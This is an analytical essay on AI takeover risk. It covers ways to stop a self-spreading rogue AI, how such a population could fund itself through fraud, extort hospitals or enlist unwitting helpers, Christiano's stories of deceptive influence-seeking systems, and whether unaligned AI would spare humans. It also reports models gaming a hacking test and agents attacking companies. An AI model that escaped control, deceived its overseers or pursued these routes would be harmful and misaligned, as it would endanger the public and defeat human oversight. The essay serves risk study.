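The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse to about a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-protected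 buildings. The pulses might instead bring down the electricity grid, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. One approach is to stop the main network companies from telling each other where to send traffic, which would require control of many companies outside the United States. Another is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This might be more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. A capable AI might not need the directory,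 which exists mainly for people's convenience.

Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Vermeer considers this impossible to do quickly enough to help. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic and slow the AI's spread. The disruption would cause enormous harm, because banking, emergency services and industrial control systems rely on the internet. None of these methods would delete the existing copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

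The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative. A hunter would have an important advantage in computing power because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But tight restrictions might make a hunter too weak, and one with enough freedom to win might itself be hard to control, which could leave people with two self-spreading AIs to stop.

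Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread around the world, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre or isolating part of a network. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to a crisis that is already global, and is little guide to whether a hundred copies could be stopped in their first week.

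## How could the spread lead to a catastrophe?

Most owners of computers infected with the Conficker worm carried on as usual for years. People might be able to live with a population of AI copies in the same way, even if nobody could remove it. Whether the copies caused a catastrophe would depend on what they could do besides survive.

### Nuisance, disaster, extinction

To be a costly nuisance, a rogue AI population only has to keep renting or stealing the machines it runs on. Its victims would lose money to fraud, and companies would spend more on security, as they already do to protect themselves from human criminals.

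To cause a disaster that kills many people but allows recovery, the AI would have to damage several essential services at once, faster than people could repair them. Ordinary malware has come nowhere near this. Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread worldwide, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over about ten days. A catastrophic attack would have to keep electricity, water or payments down across whole countries for weeks. An engineered disease could do as much harm, but making one takes materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge.

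To cause an existential catastrophe, the AI would have to keep winning after people knew about it and had organised against it. It would also have to manage without human workers or keep them working for it. Computers need electricity, and power stations need staff and spare parts, so if the AI's copies killed everyone tomorrow, they would soon lose their electricity supply.

### Living off crime

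In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Segerie and Gédéon expect that a population of AIs that earns enough to cover its own costs would grow, then level off and persist, something like an endemic virus. They don't expect the first AI of this kind to kill everyone.

Besides committing fraud, such a population could sell hacking or scams to human criminals. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI exterminating humanity than of people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". A rogue population would give such people another supplier, and no company could suspend their accounts. But this would add little to the danger if the rogue AIs were no more capable than the open-weight models criminals can already run themselves.

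A population of AIs that depends on the internet has a reason not to wreck it. Serious damage is more likely to come from its customers, its mistakes, or threats it makes to stop people from deleting it. For example, it might lock hospitals' files and offer to release them if the authorities left its machines alone.

Franzen also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Even this would not be an existential catastrophe as long as people still controlled the cables, buildings and power supply. But they might have to shut down the internet to get rid of the AI, and Segerie and Gédéon point out that cities would eventually starve without the internet, because the world's logistics depend on it.

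### Winning from outside

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known account of how an escaped AI could take control. In its story, a company trains a model called Sable, which gets copies of itself running on computers outside the company's control. The copies raise money, partly by theft, and recruit people, many of whom don't know what they are working for. Sable then arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. Desperate for treatments and short of workers, people give AI systems more computing power and more robots. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

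In this plot, people build their own replacements, which solves the problem of the power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where anyone can predict who will win but not the moves. In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. An escaped AI would start with a few hacked or rented machines against people who hold nearly all the world's money, weapons and computers, so it would need an enormous advantage in skill.

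In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith worries about AI systems that can make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Replication tests measure little of this. An AI could be good at the system administration they require but very bad at running a secret weapons programme.

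Sable also depends on human helpers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that researchers testing AI persuasion usually ask people to give up little or nothing, for example by donating a £20 bonus to charity. If they are right, an AI could not persuade laboratory staff to knowingly help it end the world.

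But it might not have to. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because only the person combining the pieces knows the plan. Human helpers wouldn't know the plan either if an AI divided it into harmless-looking jobs and paid for each one.

### Outmatched by other AI

Critics of Segerie and Gédéon focused on the rivals that even a very capable escaped AI would have. One replied that escaped AI would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' AI with far less compute. If it spent a lot of money, it would attract the police, as any large criminal organisation does. The critic granted that a superintelligent AI could manage all this, but thought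 the danger overrated for AI at or slightly above human level. The critic compared worrying about such AI to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive.

A rough comparison of compute supports the critic. The fraud income implied by METR's estimates would pay for at most about 23,000 processors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that his company would have well over a million running by the end of that year. The whole population would therefore have had about 2% as many as OpenAI. A model that OpenAI could train in three months on 100,000 processors would take the population 13 months, even if its scattered machines worked together as efficiently as those in a data centre and none had to earn money in the meantime.

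After that, the outcome depends on who grows faster. If the population starts with 1% of a company's compute, this is how long it takes to catch up:

| Population's compute doubles every | If the company's doubles every 12 months | If the company's doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Never | Never |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | Never |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 7 months | 8 months |

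Worms have doubled much faster than once a month, but they did so by infecting ordinary computers and household devices. To train a leading model, the population would need expensive processors, whose owners would soon notice the loss.

An escaped agent could improve without training anything. In their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. The agent could download and switch to each new open-weight model, or steal a company's newest weights if it was good enough at hacking. An agent that cared about its own goals might hesitate to switch, because the new model might not share them. It could avoid this problem by improving its scaffolding and notes instead.

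Segerie and Gédéon also expect selection to help push any adaptable AI that people can't remove towards a full takeover. This could be much slower than deliberate engineering inside companies, so it matters most if the companies stop that engineering.

Several people in the discussion thought escaped AI could continue to improve even if governments halted AI development because it had become too dangerous. One participant guessed that powerful escaped AI would make such a pause about 20% less likely to work. The critic answered that a world able to pause AI development could easily hold back escaped AI too. That seems right for any operation large enough to train a leading model, but less so for smaller operations. A pause requires the cooperation of a few well-known companies, but removing every copy of an escaped AI would require the cooperation of millions of computer owners, who were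 slow to deal with the Conficker worm.

An escaped AI might also get help from AI systems still inside a company, which have the compute it lacks. Copies of the same model would presumably share whatever unintended goals it had. Leaving notes and tools for each other could be enough for them to coordinate, as it was for OpenAI's agents. The AI inside the company would be the more dangerous of the two, however. The escaped copy would mainly provide somewhere to keep plans and tools where the developer couldn't look.

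The critic's argument is convincing if better AI is defending against the AI that escapes, but it isn't reassuring if the better AI is misaligned too. The critic considered the millions of models that people will deploy on purpose "much more concerning" than the escaped ones.

Escaped AI might matter most as a warning. If a population of rogue AIs did visible harm before any AI was strong enough to keep control for good, the public would see that people can lose control of AI. Segerie and Gédéon said their main uncertainty was whether convincing warnings would come in time. A population that was only slightly annoying might instead teach people to put up with it, as they do with spam.

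### Spreading with permission

AI systems can spread widely without escaping, because companies and governments install them. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could go wrong.

One way this could happen is slowly. AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and widens the gap between these and the goals they care about. A police force told to reduce reported crime might learn to suppress complaints. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having the effect they wanted. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system gets more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree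 that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a time.

The other way is sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake and, like Carlsmith's schemers, score well to get it. If people then gave more authority to the systems that seemed nicest, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. These systems would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack left society too weak to cope with many automated systems failing together. Each would then gain more by securing its position after the collapse than by continuing to cooperate. One failure would set off others, and frightened people would add to the confusion.

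Christiano thinks such a catastrophe might look much like an ordinary breakdown at first, but afterwards people would share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. He also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

AI systems at many organisations are much more likely to fail together if they run the same model. Suppose a hundred banks, utilities and government offices each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail is less than one in ten million. If all hundred systems run the same model with the same hidden flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases, so an organisation that tested only its own system would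 see no difference.

Neither of Christiano's stories requires an AI to copy its weights or break into a computer. The systems run on their owners' machines with permission. An owner could switch off any one of them, but society could not manage if they were all switched off. Ruling out self-replication therefore does not rule out this kind of catastrophe.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI never disobeys anyone. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems do the work and fight the wars, that pressure disappears, much as governments that live on oil money can ignore their citizens. Voters could still object, but by then AI might also be producing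 most of what they read and advising the politicians they elect. Losing control of one institution would also make it harder for people to correct the others.

One objection is that people would still own the machines. The result might then be rule by a few very rich people, which would be bad but would leave some of humanity in control. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this might not last, because owners who insisted on making their own decisions would lose out to owners who let AI decide. That depends on competition staying fierce and on nobody agreeing to limit it. People have limited other kinds of harmful competition, such as child labour, though it took a long time.

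The sudden collapse requires AI systems with lasting aims of their own, and there is still little evidence of such systems. The slow decline is easier to believe in because it requires only that people keep rewarding what they can measure, as they already do. But people would also have many years to change course.

### AI as a "normal" technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the strongest general objection to these stories. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can remain in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

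Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what an AI system can do, from power, how far it can change the world. Pessimists tend to assume that very capable AI will get power whatever people do, so they think the outcome depends on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, but want to stop power from increasing too. Organisations can give each system only the access it needs for its job, monitor and audit what it does, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and make its important actions reversible.

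They think businesses have good reasons to do this anyway. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability might turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit. By contrast, they don't expect more observation to settle the chance of a nuclear war. For speculative risks, they favor research and precautions that would be useful anyway, such as better cybersecurity, before restrictions on who may have powerful AI.

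AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this category and the claim that people can control AI without aligning it. The group, which is known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objects to setting a risk aside for being speculative. An uncertain danger can still be large. Astronomers had years to keep measuring the asteroid YR4 and knew which measurements would give the answer, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a future AI's goals.

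Other critics accept part of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agrees with them about jobs, where the effects have so far been slow, but disagrees about danger, because AI develops harmful abilities that its makers did not foresee.

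In that reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an escaped agent, which can break in without anyone trusting it first, so the robot in the paperclip example is no guide to it. Against such threats they rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that automated tools, free to everyone, have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders came to benefit from them. But for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect real danger now for schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that the US government has been bad at the patient work resilience requires.

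Resilience is a good defense against rogue AIs that live off crime, because it limits the damage regardless of what causes it. It helps less with systems that people have chosen to depend on. *AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree is a concern but consider a separate subject. The paper therefore doesn't cover Christiano's scenario of generals whose orders have no effect.

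Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Ten months later, OpenAI failed to notice for days that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that simple precautions would have prevented this, but simple precautions don't protect anyone if a leading developer neglects them.

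The deepest disagreement is about whether trying out AI systems before trusting them will weed out the dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trials in unimportant jobs will. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI to catch it lying. Christiano expects the same trials to favour systems that are good at seeming safe, especially once the systems understand the trials better than the people running them. Hacker-Opus gives some support to each side, because it looked safe in ordinary alignment tests but proved unsafe in simulated break-ins.

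## Might an AI with unintended goals still bring about something good?

Even if AI systems with unintended goals end up in control, the case for catastrophe still depends on the often unstated claim that they would do something terrible or worthless with the world. They might instead leave people alone, or build a civilisation that is good in its own way.

The hope that an AI would look after the people alive today is separate from the hope that it would do something good with the rest of the universe. One AI might look after every living person but turn everything beyond the Earth into paperclips, while another might kill everyone and fill the universe with creatures that lead wonderful lives.

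### Goals without limits, values without slack

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on Boracay, one of his examples, as for curing diseases. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

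The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom did add that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That seemed natural in 2012, but it is much less obvious for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

An AI might get human values only slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that this could be as bad as getting them completely wrong. Unless the future is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human values, he wrote, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is a mind that shares all human values except a dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that enjoys feelings of discovery, love and friendship without discovering anything, or loving or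 helping anyone. Another example is an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences at all, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

An obvious objection is that boredom is useful. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, so any successful AI should develop something like it. Yudkowsky replies that such an AI would explore only as much as exploring pays, and a simple model shows how little that can be. Suppose an agent has T days. Each day it can try a new experience, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or repeat the best one so far. After n experiences, the best has an average quality of n/(n + 1). If the agent plans to explore for n days and then repeat the best, its expected total is

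n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

which is highest when n = √(2T + 2) − 1. With 10,000 days, the agent should explore for about 140 of them, or 1.4%. With a million days, it should explore for about 1,413, or 0.14%. The longer it lives, the smaller the share of its life it spends on anything new. An AI in a changing world would have reason to explore for longer, but only while exploring served its goal.

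The fragility argument is strongest when a single set of goals governs everything and the AI pursues those goals to the limit. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts disaster under roughly the same conditions. If many AI systems with different goals shared control, a value missing from one might survive in another. No two people have exactly the same values, so if the argument applied to every small difference, it would also imply that a future shaped by a stranger's values would be worthless, which few people believe.

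Yudkowsky doesn't think every human value is critical. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. It adds that if aliens had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". An AI could therefore lack a sense of humour or a love of music and still create something worthwhile, so a wider range of AI values would be good enough than *Value is Fragile* suggests.

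### Could people pay their way?

Some people hope that AI would find it profitable to trade with humans, however much more productive it was. This hope has a respectable economic basis in the law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. They could instead trade, with Freedonia making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania making 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swapping 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country would still have 30 of each, but Freedonia would work 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both would gain even though Freedonia makes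 both goods faster.

The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and produce more on it than Sylvania would ever have sold. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million horses and mules by 1960.

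In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Trade protects people while the AI needs human workers, but that protection ends when machines can do their jobs, unless something else stops the AI from taking what it wants. Property rights that AIs maintained among themselves might cover people too, but European settlers respected each other's property while taking land from Native Americans.

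### Is the Earth too small to bother with?

The Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky argues that the AI wouldn't do this just because the loss is small. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which is the same share of his wealth and which Arnault won't send you just because he can afford it.

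Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that the Earth would need. One commenter thought a fairer comparison would be asking Arnault to let you keep something you already have. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's narrow point that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect an AI to spare the Earth. Arnault gives money to things he cares about, so someone who expects an AI to spare the Earth needs a reason to think it would care.

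Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI wouldn't stop at a modest amount of energy. He says that if OpenAI's AI ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack a program that had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test set-up, used it to start the program, and made it output the answer.

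That example shows that o1 was persistent, but not that its goal was unlimited, since it had no further use for the program once it had the answer. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied to a population of AIs, because a single AI with a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy could take the sunlight that all the others would have left alone, unless they stopped it.

Soares gives three reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, it could use the Sun's energy and leave the Earth to freeze, and it could prevent people from building a rival AI.

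The energy in living things is a weak motive for an AI to destroy them. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on a square metre. If so, burning everything alive on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. Soares says even that would be reason enough for a truly indifferent AI, as long as the gain outweighed the resources spent collecting it. The danger of a rival is a better reason, at least while the AI's hold on power is uncertain. Once its hold is secure, according to one of Soares's critics, the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person.

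### Is a little concern enough?

Christiano's reply to Soares's essay is the most important counter-argument. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month, while it expanded more carefully. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources.

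Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly have a tiny preference in our favour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He sees no reason to be confident that an AI's preferences would be tidy enough to leave out the civilisation that made it.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs, because moving a few days faster could decide which one won, even if the speed gained them nothing overall. A weak AI might also kill people to secure its victory. A little concern for people would not prevent either. On this view, an AI that barely wins is more dangerous to people living at the time than one that wins easily.

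Soares replied that the AI might care slightly about "something kinda like humans" and build an improved version of us instead, much as people who love nature might redesign wild animals' lives to remove the suffering. He insisted that his essay was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

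An AI that cares slightly about people might still refuse to give up even a small share of its resources for them. Suppose it could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth would mean giving up one of them. If each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before, losing one would hardly matter to it. But if every galaxy is worth the same, the AI will spare people only if it values them more than everything it could do with that galaxy's hundred billion stars. Christiano's argument is much stronger in the first case, and nobody knows which kind of preferences an AI would have.

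Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people an AI takeover would kill. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared themselves or because they hoped to trade with others who did, such as aliens. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or locked in an industrial race. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70% chance that the motive would exist and be enough, before he adjusts for the chance of stronger concern. He then adds the risk that AIs would kill people to take over, or because they actively wanted to. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

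These figures depend heavily on the 85%. One reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance of training producing it at 1%. The reader reasoned that if training had made an AI care about real people, it would probably have prevented the takeover too. This assumes that training instills either all good values or none. Training could give an AI some concern for people but a stronger desire for something else, just as many people care about animals but care more about other things.

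The same reader's example shows how little such concern might achieve. Suppose an AI loses one point for each person it kills, gains ten for each star it gives to humans and gains a thousand for each star it uses itself. It would give up a few million stars to keep eight billion people alive, but it would never willingly give them any star it could use itself. People would survive on whatever the AI set aside for them and have no say over the rest.

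An AI could also care about people in a way they would hate. It might want them to smile all the time, or to live in conditions that suited its own idea of a good life. Because of this possibility, some critics of Christiano think an AI that cares slightly about people is more frightening than an indifferent one, which would have no reason to keep people alive and miserable.

### Would AI be a good successor?

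People could die out and still leave something valuable behind. Christiano's 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* asks which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs we could reasonably hand the universe to even though they didn't share our preferences. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* stresses that this is a different question from whether an AI's own welfare matters. Most people think a cow's suffering matters, for example, without thinking that cows would be good successors.

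Christiano thinks people who would welcome any AI civilisation are comparing AI to our children. He finds it just as realistic to compare it to a company. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit, rather than descendants who make strange art.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett quotes this passage but is more sympathetic to the AI. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of welfare, counting every conscious being or, in another version, every being with preferences. On that view, an automated PepsiCo with billions of contented workers could be very valuable. Barnett is therefore not very sympathetic to slowing AI down for the sake of alignment.

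The workers would be happy only by luck, though. An AI that wanted only profit would have no reason to make them happy unless that made them more productive. Animals evolved to feel pain because pain guides behaviour effectively, and an AI that didn't mind suffering might design its workers the same way, which could be worse than leaving the universe empty.

*Paperclips can't fight back* argues that AIs with many different goals would do well to spread intelligence through the universe and keep it diverse, since a heap of paperclips can't defend itself. This is a more hopeful version of instrumental convergence, but an AI would keep these other minds only while they were useful, and they could be useful without having good lives.

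Christiano's example of a possible good successor is much more like us. In it, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show it the real world and hand over control. Its members might be good successors for the same reason we would hope to be if someone else were simulating us. They would have evolved as we did, and people could first test whether they would treat others generously. The proposal is far beyond present technology, and if simulated animals can feel, it would also repeat all the suffering of evolution. Christiano uses it to show that an AI could be worth having without being aligned. Critics replied that the example works only because such a civilisation would probably share many of our values, which pessimists say most AIs would lack.

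People who discuss these futures usually have to judge them by their own standards. Soares's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) calls a future a "strong utopia" if it achieves at least 95% of its potential value. When a reader asked what counted as value, another answered that readers should use their own conception of it. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that human standards are provincial and an AI's would be just as good. He argues that wanting a future full of strange and varied minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer would not share. *Alignment and succession* warns that anyone who treats all desires as equally valid has no grounds to object when an AI fulfils its own by taking over the universe.

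People often treat both extinction and misaligned takeover as futures worth roughly nothing, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes avoiding both as one prevailing approach to improving the future. For takeover, "roughly nothing" is better read as an average over very different outcomes, some good and some worse than nothing. Even a universe of harmless paperclips might be worse than human extinction if the AI took over space where other life could otherwise have arisen.

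### Would a cleverer AI be a kinder one?

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, have another reason for hope. A superintelligent AI might discover moral truths in the same way it discovers truths about physics, and then act on them. This would require that moral truths exist, that the AI finds them, and that knowing them changes its goals.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An AI might be very good at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to understand morality. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be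 very good at planning his life around it.

Bostrom's reply shows that an intelligent AI need not be good, but not that it is unlikely to be. A moral realist can still hope that moral understanding comes with good reasoning about everything else. Arguments helped persuade people to abolish slavery, which gives this hope some support. But those people already cared about others to some extent, and an AI might not.

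A perfectly moral AI might not save us, either. If total utilitarianism is true, such an AI might conclude that it should replace humanity with happier beings that need less energy.

### Values learned from human writing

The best reason to think AI will share some of our values is that today's models learn from us. To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people love, fear and find tedious. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI made by copying a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is much less alien than the sand-counting AI he used to illustrate his thesis, although it isn't a copy of anyone's brain.

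The weakness of this argument is that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Human writing describes every kind of person, including tyrants, and a model can imitate any of them. Training by reward then changes the model's behaviour further. The model can end up acting on some values but not others, as when one of the agents attacking Hugging Face objected to tricking a person by email.

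Human values might not protect us even if an AI inherited them faithfully. Many people are fond of animals and still eat them. An AI with the same attitude towards weaker creatures would care about us a little, which is all Christiano's argument requires, but it could still do us a great deal of harm, as people do to chickens.

An AI's training on human writing is a better reason to hope that some people would survive than to hope that the AI would create a good world. People might survive if the AI had even a slight preference for keeping them alive, as long as no stronger preference overrode it. To create a good world, the AI would have to want the things that make life worthwhile, and keep wanting them as it became more powerful.

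Christiano concludes that people should prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, they could still hand over control later, but they could not reverse the decision if they handed it over now. This caution could harm the AIs themselves if their welfare matters. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would then be extremely challenging to avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating the AI. For example, retraining a system until it wants what we want looks like a sensible precaution if the system is a tool, but looks much harder to justify if it is a being whose welfare matters.

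## How likely is this, and how soon?

Most people who put a number on the risk from AI don't show how they got it, but Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. He broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070, estimated how likely each claim was if all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Claim | Estimate | Product so far |
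|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, together doing more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
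| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result of about 5% "highly-unstable" and added a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit the six claims. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

The first two claims look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four estimates gives 9.9%. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each of the first five original estimates by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering them by ten gives 1.8%.

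None of Carlsmith's six claims is about AI copying itself. The catastrophe he describes could come from systems that never leave their owners' machines, so his 5% is not an estimate for AI that spreads beyond control.

### What multiplication can get wrong

A common complaint is that splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the final estimate too low. Suppose an argument has four steps, and nobody knows whether AI is hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of coming true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. If hard and easy are equally likely, each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. The true chance of all four is about 33%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

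Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake in principle, since he estimates each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. In the example, the right figures are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%. But few people would guess those figures without doing the sums. To judge how likely Carlsmith's fifth claim is, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The AI in that world is clearly dangerous, which raises the estimate, but people there are also frightened and may already have recalled products and passed new laws, which lowers it.

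A chain also leaves out other routes to the same end. If a second, independent route had a 5% chance, the total would be nearly 10%. The result also depends on how many steps are listed. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but splitting each into two steps that also seem 90% likely gives 28%. A pessimist can use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion by listing six things that must all go right for people to keep control. If each has an 80% chance, people keep control only 26% of the time.

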